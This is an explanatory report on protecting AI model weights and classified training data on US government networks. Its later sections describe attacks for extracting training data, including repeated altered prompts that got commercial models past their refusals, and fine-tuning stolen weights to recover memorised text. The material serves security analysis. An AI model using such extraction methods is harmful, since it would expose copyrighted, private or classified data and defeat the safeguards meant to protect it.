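# Keeping AI models secret for decades in classified government systems

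## What is secret in an AI system that runs on classified networks?

Governments have begun to run large AI models on computer networks reserved for secret information. Most of the public record is American. US agencies use commercial models, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulation and the study of military targets. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has also discussed training some models on secret material. Such a system holds several secrets, which belong to different owners and become outdated at different rates, so it helps to consider them separately before asking how well anyone can protect them.

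### How a model holds information

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which are set during training. For a language model, the developer starts with random weights and feeds in text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program measures the error, which is large when the actual next token got a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, replacing the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to every weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of words. What the model learns is spread across the weights, with no single place that holds a given document, though the model can sometimes reproduce pieces of the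 training text.

Training produces a file of weights. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has the file, knows the architecture (the structure of the function that uses the weights) and owns suitable chips can run the model without the training data or the months of computing that produced it.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. When an analyst pastes a secret report into a prompt and gets a summary, the report remains in the prompt, the answer, any logs and the machine's working memory, but not in the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, either changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones alongside them. Once somebody fine-tunes a model on secret reports, those reports have shaped the model file, so security officers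 have to treat the file as secret too.

### Classified networks, Impact Levels and air gaps

The United States classifies sensitive information at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. It further restricts some intelligence as Sensitive Compartmented Information. Only people cleared for a particular compartment may see that compartment's information, and only inside a SCIF, a room or building accredited for the purpose. The government approves each classified network for a given level and keeps it separate from the public internet.

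The defence department grades its cloud services by Impact Level. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data up to secret, but sources disagree about Impact Level 7 (IL7). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) puts both levels at secret. Breaking Defense is probably right. It is a specialist outlet, a second label for the same level would have little point, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) also reserves IL7 for "highly restricted data".

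A system has an air gap when it has no connection to outside networks. People often use the term loosely for any classified network, but a large classified network can link thousands of users in many buildings, each of whom already has access to it. Even a truly air-gapped machine needs someone to carry in software updates and new models.

Much of the publicity about military AI concerns unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil, the department's secure, general chatbot platform. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by July 2026, when the department's AI chief was still "looking at" moving it to higher classification levels. The user count therefore doesn't show how many people use AI on classified networks.

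### The separate secrets

| Secret | Usual owner | Who must not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a commercial model | The company that trained it | Foreign states, rival companies, and any customer staff who might copy the file |
| Training data | The company for its commercial data, the government for classified data | For classified data, anyone without the right clearance and a need to know, which includes most company staff and many officials |
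| Algorithmic insights (training methods and design knowledge) | The company, or a government laboratory that builds its own model | Foreign states and rival companies |
| Fine-tuned variants | Often mixed: company weights, government data or requirements | Foreign states, rival vendors, and staff without clearance for the data used |
| Prompts and outputs | The government | Foreign states, uncleared vendor staff, and officials without a need to know |
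| Encryption keys | Whoever controls the storage, often the government on its own network | Everyone except a few custodians and the machines that need them |

A thief can take some of these without the others. Algorithmic insights are mostly in engineers' heads and in code, and a company can hand over weights for inference without explaining how it made them. Training inside a government facility weakens that separation because at least some of the training code has to be brought in too. Prompts reveal what an agency wants to know and, by what they leave out, what it already knows. A spy who has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, a short string of digits, to decrypt them.

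Fine-tuned variants are the least settled case. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that list work on "OpenAI Mission Models". One version of the contract defines these as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this version was a draft and that the signed contract has no such wording. A government lawyer had earlier confirmed it as the signed text, then withdrew the confirmation. The contract for classified networks, dated 27 February 2026, also has a heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. So the deal probably includes special variants, whatever its exact terms, and a description of what such a model will and won't do can be sensitive even if no classified data went into it.

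How much harm a loss would do, and to whom, depends on whether the system uses a commercial model copied onto a classified network, a model trained on classified data, or a small model carried in a vehicle or weapon.

### Commercial models copied onto classified networks

This arrangement has the best public documentation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also had models on classified networks before the 2026 agreements. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer on US classified networks and the first to supply custom models to national security customers.

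At first, the government's copy of a model contains the company's secrets but no government secrets. The company also keeps the same weights, or similar ones, in its own data centers, and a thief might well try to steal them there first. Stealing the government's copy would reveal nothing about intelligence operations unless the thief also took the prompts and outputs.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon widened the arrangement. Its release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies that will deploy their AI capabilities at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Press counts from that day range from six to eight, but all describe the same set of agreements. The first version of the release listed seven companies, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon announces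 AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia* and by Martin. Breaking Defense reports that Oracle joined a few hours later, which brought the final number to eight. The headline figure of six in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) leaves out Google, whose deal had become public earlier that week.

The agreements only gave permission for deployment. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, and the announcement gave neither dates nor prices. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described the eight companies as a mix of proprietary model makers, infrastructure companies and open-source providers. Once an open-source developer has published a model's weights, the government gains nothing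 by hiding its copy of them. The remaining secrets are the prompts, the outputs and whatever the government adds by fine-tuning.

Anthropic was missing from the list because of a dispute over limits on military use. By September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other vendors and expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Michael's remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Somebody also has to account for the old copies of weights that a change of vendor on that scale leaves behind.

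### Models trained on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, commercial language models had processed classified data but had not been trained on it, and earlier training contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

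The sourcing for these reports is thin. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reprints the opening of the story, which cites two people familiar with how such operations work. They said a copy of the model would be brought together with the classified data in a data center accredited for classified government projects. Most of the rest comes from one unnamed defence official, who expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. The official said the department would still own the data, and that company staff with the right clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder, citing the same official, adds that the department meant to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon did not comment. Officials have confirmed that commercial models run on classified networks, but these accounts contain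 no official confirmation that anyone will train them there.

No public evidence that the training has begun seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The nearest step came in July, when CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the large developers, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a joint cloud service for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* lists model training and fine-tuning among the service's functions, inside SCIF-accredited data centers. Leidos will handle the accreditation and secure architecture, which Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes as the parts that a commercial cloud provider cannot do. The two vendors are advertising a capability, which makes the March plan more feasible but doesn't show that an agency has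 taken it up. The custom versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon has since launched are even weaker evidence, because they run on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*.

If the plan goes ahead, the weights themselves become a government secret, because they may carry traces of surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The first risk may be exposure within the department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the whole department could give information to staff who lack the clearance for it. A document store can check a reader's clearance for each file, but there is no equivalent check within a set of weights, so the simple remedy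 is to restrict the whole model to people cleared for everything that went into it. Engadget also relays an assurance that the information would not become public because these versions would be for military use only, though this holds only as long as nobody steals the weights.

### Models carried in vehicles and weapons

A drone or vehicle may lose its radio link, so any model it depends on has to run on board, and limits on power and memory keep that model small. The owner must assume that an enemy will capture the machine with the model's weights on it and have plenty of time to examine it.

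Little public information exists about classified AI models on edge devices, meaning machines in the field that do their own computing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with no models on such devices. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* reports that the contractor BigBear.ai has a local device that runs stored models with or without a network connection and supports work up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. The announcement concerns a computer for operators and doesn't mention weapons, but it shows that model weights are being stored outside large data centers, on equipment a person can pick up.

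### Why the company and the government guard against each other

In an ordinary secret programme, the government owns the secret and its contractors keep it under government rules. A commercial model on a classified network partly reverses this, because the government's machines hold a company's most valuable property, the model's weights. An administrator with full control of those machines could copy the weights, so the company needs assurance that they are safe from its own customer as well as from foreign spies.

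The government worries that its own secrets will leak. A software company normally monitors how its product behaves, collects logs and sends out updates, and on a classified network each of these practices could expose secrets. Fortune (2026) describes a small industry, worth perhaps $2 billion by one founder's estimate, that exists to let agencies use commercial models without revealing sensitive information.

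Companies and agencies have settled this in different ways. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a court filing in which Anthropic states that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had a motive to stress this because it was contesting the Pentagon's claim that it was a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, defending its own deal in public, describes something closer to joint operation, in which it runs and updates its safety software on the classified deployment and sends cleared engineers to work with the government. An arrangement like Anthropic's keeps the vendor away from the government's prompts, but the vendor has to trust the government with its weights. OpenAI's gives the vendor more control but brings more of its people close to classified work.

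The Pentagon and its AI suppliers exchange information as well as software. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained through a records lawsuit. The contracts allow four AI companies to receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. When the government released the documents, it withheld the descriptions of later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

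Training a model on classified data would put the company's secrets and the government's into one file, the model's weights. The company could not use those weights in its commercial products, and the government could not give them to a rival vendor without revealing the first company's work. According to published accounts of the March plan, the department would keep the data, but the accounts don't make clear who would own the model.

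## Why might a trained model have to stay secret for decades?

A secret's secrecy period is the time during which disclosing it would do harm. A file of model weights combines several kinds of information, each with its own secrecy period. The model's general abilities might be worth hiding for a year, while a report in its training data could identify an informant who will still be alive in 2060. Nobody can separate the secret parts of the weights from the harmless parts, so the whole file has to stay secret until the last of these periods ends.

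### American time limits

President Obama signed the main US classification rules, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, publishes the order, and it still seems to be in force. Politico's *White House launches new war on secrecy* (2022) quoted a White House memo about "revising or replacing" it, but no replacement had appeared by December 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* treated the order as current. In August 2026, the oversight office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* still named it as the source of the classification rules.

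Under the order, the official who first classifies information must set a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the information stays classified for 10 years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

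An agency head can exempt specific information from the 25-year deadline on any of nine grounds. Three could easily apply to a military AI model: that disclosure would weaken an intelligence method still in use, impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system, or reveal current vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. Exempt records normally open after 50 years. Those that would reveal a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay closed for 75 years, and in "extraordinary cases" agencies can propose other information for the same treatment. To keep records closed for longer than 75 years, an agency needs formal approval from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials and experts who settle classification disputes.

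Many retired models may be destroyed without ever being declassified. If a record has no permanent historical value and is classified for more than 25 years, it stays classified until its scheduled destruction date. It is unclear whether archivists would consider a set of model weights historically valuable.

The 10-year and 25-year declassification deadlines don't apply to nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls Restricted Data. It stays secret until the Department of Energy decides to release it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) describes it as the most notable exception to a system that otherwise depends almost entirely on executive orders, because Congress put it under the Act. Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 runs on a classified supercomputer, designs nuclear weapons, so prompts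 and answers there could well contain Restricted Data. If a laboratory fine-tuned a model on weapon designs, the model's weights would have no declassification date either.

These are all legal limits, and the harm from disclosure often ends sooner. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that two sets of 9/11 Commission records are still secret as their 25-year deadline approaches, although the commission wanted them released. One is a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings from the three years before the attacks. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the Pentagon's deputy secretary blames its outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and orders a trial of AI tools to help. The date when a model's secrecy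 officially ends is therefore better evidence of how long staff will have to guard it than of how long a thief could benefit from stealing it.

### One file with many end dates

When somebody writes a new document from several classified sources, Executive Order 13526 requires the writer to carry forward the longest period among them. If source i dates from year y and has a period of d years, the new document stays classified until the largest value of y + d. Suppose an agency trains a model in 2027 on three reports:

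- a 2018 report with a 25-year period, which ends in 2043
- a 2024 report with a 10-year period, which ends in 2034
- a 2026 report with a 10-year period, which ends in 2036

The model would stay secret until 2043. That date could move to 2101 if the training data also included a fourth report, from 2026, that would expose a human source.

The order was written for documents, so treating a model as derived from its training data is an interpretation, though a cautious security officer has little choice but to adopt it.

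A model trained on many classified reports will almost certainly inherit a long secrecy period. Suppose that only one report in a thousand has a 25-year period and that an agency picks 10,000 reports at random. The chance that none of them has a 25-year period is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The agency could filter out such reports by their markings, but the markings are unreliable. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Derivative decisions carry over earlier markings, and there were more than 800 of them for each original decision, so one official's overcautious date can spread to many documents and set the secrecy period of a model trained on any of them.

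Writers of ordinary documents can mark which portions are classified and, if the secret portion is small, move it to a separate addendum and release the rest. Neither is possible with a model's weights. The nearest equivalent is to keep the classified documents out of training and put them in the prompt when an analyst needs them. But then the model never learns the patterns that run through the whole archive, which may be the reason the agency wanted to train it.

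### When unclassified data adds up to a secret

A model trained only on unclassified documents may still be classified. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and disclosing it would damage national security. For example, one ship's fuel order, dockyard booking or notice about crew leave is harmless, but ten years of these records for every ship in a fleet might show when the fleet is short of vessels.

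Training finds relationships across many small items. A model trained on the fleet's paperwork might predict the next shortage for anyone who asked, even if nobody had written the pattern down. The same problem affects the Pentagon's reported plan to begin with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Anyone can buy the images, but a selection of several thousand showing one type of missile launcher, labelled by government analysts, could reveal what those analysts look for and how well they recognise it.

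Compilation also makes it harder to set an end date for secrecy. The separate items have no classification periods to carry forward, so an official has to choose one for the combination, and the order gives little guidance on how quickly a pattern becomes outdated.

### Abilities age fast

The usual reason to guard a model is the competitive value of its abilities, and people in the field take the threat of theft seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, a conflict of interest that they disclose and that independent reviewers examined. The ranking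 concerns the threat to models in general, not how long any one model stays worth stealing.

A trained model may need to stay secret for only a matter of months. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. If a foreign state steals a closed model in the spring and can download a comparable one for free by the autumn, the stolen copy will have lost most of its value. A government that guarded the same weights for 25 years would be protecting an obsolete model for nearly all of that time.

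This argument is close to decisive for a commercial model copied unchanged onto a classified network. Having the best model for four months could still matter a great deal to a state preparing a cyberattack, and the lag would grow if developers stopped publishing their strongest open models, but neither is a reason to keep the model secret for decades.

Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so a company's wish to stay ahead of its rivals can't justify classifying a model or keeping it classified for longer. The company has to protect that interest through its contracts and trade-secret law, unless losing the weights would also damage national security.

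### Training data and equipment last longer

The four-month figure describes general abilities, which many companies compete to build and several give away. That competition doesn't produce public copies of a navy's sonar recordings or an intelligence agency's reports. A report that identifies an informant can still do harm after better models come out, and its secrecy period is the same whether it is on paper or in an outdated model's training data. This part of the case for long secrecy depends on how much of that material a thief could recover from the weights, which is a separate technical question.

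Some information in training data goes stale quickly. A satellite photograph of a truck convoy gives the convoy's position, which is useless within days. But the same photograph shows how small an object the satellite can detect, and that stays true until somebody replaces the satellite. A model trained on thousands of such photographs has adapted to what the satellite can and can't detect.

A model can reveal the weaknesses of the equipment that uses it. Someone with a copy of a recognition model can run it on test images and learn which vehicles it misses and under what camouflage. The US government already treats similar knowledge as secret. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a classified test to decide which new AI models have advanced cyber abilities. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the loss of public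 oversight but accepts that the secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

Equipment can stay in service for decades. The newest B-52 bombers in the US Air Force date from 1962. Two of the exemptions from the 25-year declassification deadline cover intelligence methods "currently in use" and "current vulnerabilities", so secrecy can last as long as the equipment does, at least up to the 50-year limit.

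Regular retraining probably shortens the secrecy period for an imagery model working with fast-improving cameras, but much less for a model tied to old hardware. Software is easier to change than a bomber. If the owner retrains the recogniser every year, last year's blind spots may be gone, and a stolen copy would mislead the thief. But retraining can fix only errors that come from the model alone, not those that come from the sensor. A microphone that can't pick up a faint low hum won't pick it up for the new model either. A retrained model may also keep many of its predecessor's mistakes if most of the training data is the same.

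### Misuse after a leak

Nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them, whereas a company can close a customer's account or repair a software flaw. The copied weights could do grave harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some safeguards of this kind are filters that run on the company's own servers, so they would not restrict someone who stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere.

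A model can stay dangerous long after it loses its competitive value. Biology doesn't change, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 could do it equally well in 2046. But secrecy stops helping once public models offer the same assistance. That could happen soon if open-weight developers really are four months behind and don't hold back dangerous abilities.

A model may have to stay secret for decades if it has dangerous knowledge that public models lack. A model trained on a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws stays dangerous until vendors have found and repaired most of them, which could take several years. The danger from a model trained on weapon designs has no similar end point, because the physics behind the designs won't change.

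Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so officials could still have to protect a leaked model as classified even if anyone can download it.

### Three invented models

The periods in this table are rough guesses for three imaginary systems. The office assistant is a commercial model that an agency runs unchanged on a classified network. The imagery recogniser was trained on secret satellite photographs to find military vehicles. The submarine-sound classifier was trained on a navy's recordings of foreign submarines and its own, so that crews can tell them apart.

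| Part of the model | Office assistant | Imagery recogniser | Submarine-sound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive value of abilities | 1 year: free public models catch up | 5 years: rivals need time to gather comparable images | 15 years: few states have enough recordings to build one |
| Training data | None: no classified data went in | 25 years: the images show whom the agency watched and how clearly | 45 years: the recordings give away the sound of the navy's own boats |
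| Performance and blind spots of equipment | None: the model has no link to particular equipment | 15 years: its misses show how to hide from satellites still in orbit | 45 years: its misses show which boats the navy's sonar can't hear |
| Misuse after a leak | 1 year: public models then offer the same help | 5 years: another army could use it to find targets | 15 years: another navy could use it to hunt submarines |
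| **Whole file** | **1 year** | **25 years** | **45 years** |

Suppose the navy builds one class of submarine over 15 years and keeps each boat for 30. The last boat retires 45 years after the first enters service, and until then a recording of any of them could help an enemy find the rest. The navy would need an exemption from declassification at the 25-year mark, and the ground for exempting weapon-system technology seems to fit well.

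The operator might replace the classifier after three years, but it would still have to guard the old copies for another 42 years, even though no crew would be using them. That is long enough for an enemy to record an encrypted copy today and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it.

These secrecy periods depend far more on the training data than on how military a model looks. If the agency kept classified photographs and labels out of training, and nothing in the compilation was secret, the recogniser's period would fall from 25 years to 15 or fewer. If the agency fine-tuned the office assistant on reports that identify informants, the assistant's period would rise from one year to as many as 75.

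## Can classified training data be recovered from a trained model?

Researchers have recovered whole novels from a few large models, but they recovered almost nothing of many other books from the same models. The published experiments use books, web pages and computer code, so any conclusion about classified reports is an extrapolation.

### Why models memorise

A model can predict the next token in most sentences from a general grasp of language, but it can predict an arbitrary string, such as a telephone number or a codename, only by storing it. Each time the string appears in training, the update makes the model slightly more likely to produce it. In early work reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the amount of extractable text rises with both repetition and model size.

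Models can memorise text from inexact copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes evidence that models piece memories together from passages that only partly overlap. An intelligence archive probably has many such passages, because reports quote, summarise and update one another.

Fine-tuning on a small archive increases the risk of memorisation because developers often train the model on the same documents several times. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights memorised more after ten passes than after one. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a model memorised 55% of the samples tested after one pass and 61% after three. Some of this memorisation predated fine-tuning, as one model could already reproduce 120 of 917 samples. Of those 120, 107 were software licences, which are common online.

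Choosing a small model does not reliably protect the training data. The code study found that a 3-billion-weight model memorised more of its fine-tuning data than a 15-billion-weight one, but *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorised more when fine-tuning changed the weights. Tuning the prompt instead of the weights led to little memorisation at any model size.

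### Extraction, membership inference and inversion

Training-data extraction recovers pieces of the training data, such as a paragraph of a report. Membership inference tests whether a document the attacker already has was in the training set. For example, a foreign ministry could use it to test whether US intelligence had obtained one of its cables. Model inversion reconstructs typical inputs, such as a rough picture of what an imagery recogniser labels a missile launcher. The picture may not match any one photograph.

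Membership inference works poorly on language models under normal training conditions. A leading method, LiRA, compares the model's score for a document with scores from reference models trained with and without it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested LiRA on models that had seen each text once. Given one training document and one other, the attack identified the training document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training for more than one pass can make the attack more successful, which is a concern for small classified archives because they may be repeated during training.

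*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated the method's precision, partly by assuming that a large share of the candidates were training documents. If an attacker has a million candidates, of which 1,000 were in the training set, a test that catches 10% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 100 training documents and 999 others. More than 90% of the flagged documents would then be false positives. A positive result would be more reliable for the foreign ministry that already suspects a single cable was used in training, because that cable is much more likely than a typical candidate to have been in the training set.

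### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text with a simple repetitive prompt. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words), which are very unlikely to occur by chance.

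*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover 200 books from 14 models. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

The refusals and filters that commercial services add don't reliably stop extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four services the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Counting only near-exact passages of 100 words or more, they recovered 95.8% of one Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the team had sent 258 and 5,179 altered versions of the request, respectively. Most runs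 recovered 10% or less, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. All four models are now more than a year old.

Ordinary text is a better guide to secret reports than famous novels, because the internet is full of copies and quotations of the novels. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly. For comparison, they did the same with 5,000 passages written after the model's training ended, which it could not have memorised.

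When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model continued 7.54% of the training passages correctly, but results on the comparison passages suggest it would have got 1.84% right by guessing. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the model had memorised roughly 0.7% of the training passages well enough to reproduce 50 tokens.

Although 0.7% is a low rate, it would amount to 1,400 passages in an archive of 10,000 reports with 20 such passages each. The true number could be much lower, because Wikipedia text is widely copied, or higher after repeated fine-tuning. The test also supplied the correct preceding text. A thief would often lack this text, though standard headings might help with the start of a document.

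An attacker may be able to recover training data without having any of the original text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced parts of books by more than 30 other authors when given only summaries. On average, the matching passages covered 49% of a book's words.

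That average overstates memorisation, because the team counted matches as short as five words, and about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. Cooper and colleagues' comparison shows how easily short matches arise without memorisation. But some of the results are stronger evidence. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, though it had never produced a run longer than 26 words from any of the test books before.

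These experiments measure recitation, but a model can also reveal a secret, such as an informant's name, in a paraphrase. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, notes that a model trained on classified information may draw on that information in its answers without reciting it.

### What a thief gains from holding the weights

Someone who holds the weights can remove the service's filters and fine-tune the model. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a test book by a generous measure. The later one reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami's writing raised that to between 49.7% and 80.3%. *Memorization* (2025) found a less consistent effect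 in the 70-billion-weight version, where 500 or more fine-tuning examples noticeably improved recall of five books but not of four others. An agency that tests only the finished model may therefore conclude that a secret is gone when fine-tuning could still recover it.

Someone with the weights can also calculate the exact probability p that the model will produce a given passage on each attempt, even when p is too small for the passage to be found by repeated sampling. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^−21, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

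Cooper and colleagues applied such calculations to *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. The model assigned passages covering 68.5% of the novel higher probabilities than any passage in a later novel by the same author, which was not in its training data. Only 12.3% of the novel would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an ordinary user could not extract most of what the model had memorised.

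The attacker has to supply the passage, so the method is better for checking guesses than for discovering unknown text. A spy with a redacted report could try 1,000 possible names in the gap and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. The experiment used complete, known books, so it is unclear how often this would identify the right name.

A thief can also compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. This is easiest when the agency started from an open-weight model, because anyone can download the original. The total change, θ_final − θ_start, is the sum of many small training steps, so it carries information about the examples that caused them. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) searches for inputs whose gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights, combine to match that change. The mathematics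 assumes simplified training and data scaled to a standard length, so the method is still far from being able to recover an intelligence archive.

The subjects covered by the training data are easier to recover than its text. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area, with average errors as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used a model's weights to select public texts as substitutes for its unknown training data, and a model trained on those texts performed nearly as well as the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Someone with a stolen model could therefore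 learn something without recovering any text, for example that a third of the training data was reports on a single shipyard.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, D a set of training data, and D′ the same set with one record removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

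Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a thief thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain record was in the training data, studying the model can raise that to about 7% at most, ignoring δ. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

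Google has trained a language model this way from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without this protection showed some, though less in newer versions. The cost in accuracy was large:

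| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design. Even so, the developers say VaultGemma performs on par with ordinary models from about five years earlier, and it was the largest openly released model of its kind at the time.

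An agency could apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning a commercial model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data exposed, but that matters less when all the secrets are in the fine-tuning data. It would probably also reduce accuracy less than using differential privacy throughout training, because the model already has its general abilities before fine-tuning.

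A larger problem is that the guarantee covers only one record at a time. For k records, ε becomes kε. If ε is 2, a report that fills five sequences has a combined ε of 10, and an informant who appears in 50 sequences has one of 100. The model might still not reveal the informant's name, but an ε of 100 gives no useful guarantee that it won't. Differential privacy therefore protects a fact that appears once much better than one that recurs throughout the archive, and recurring facts are what an agency most wants the model to learn.

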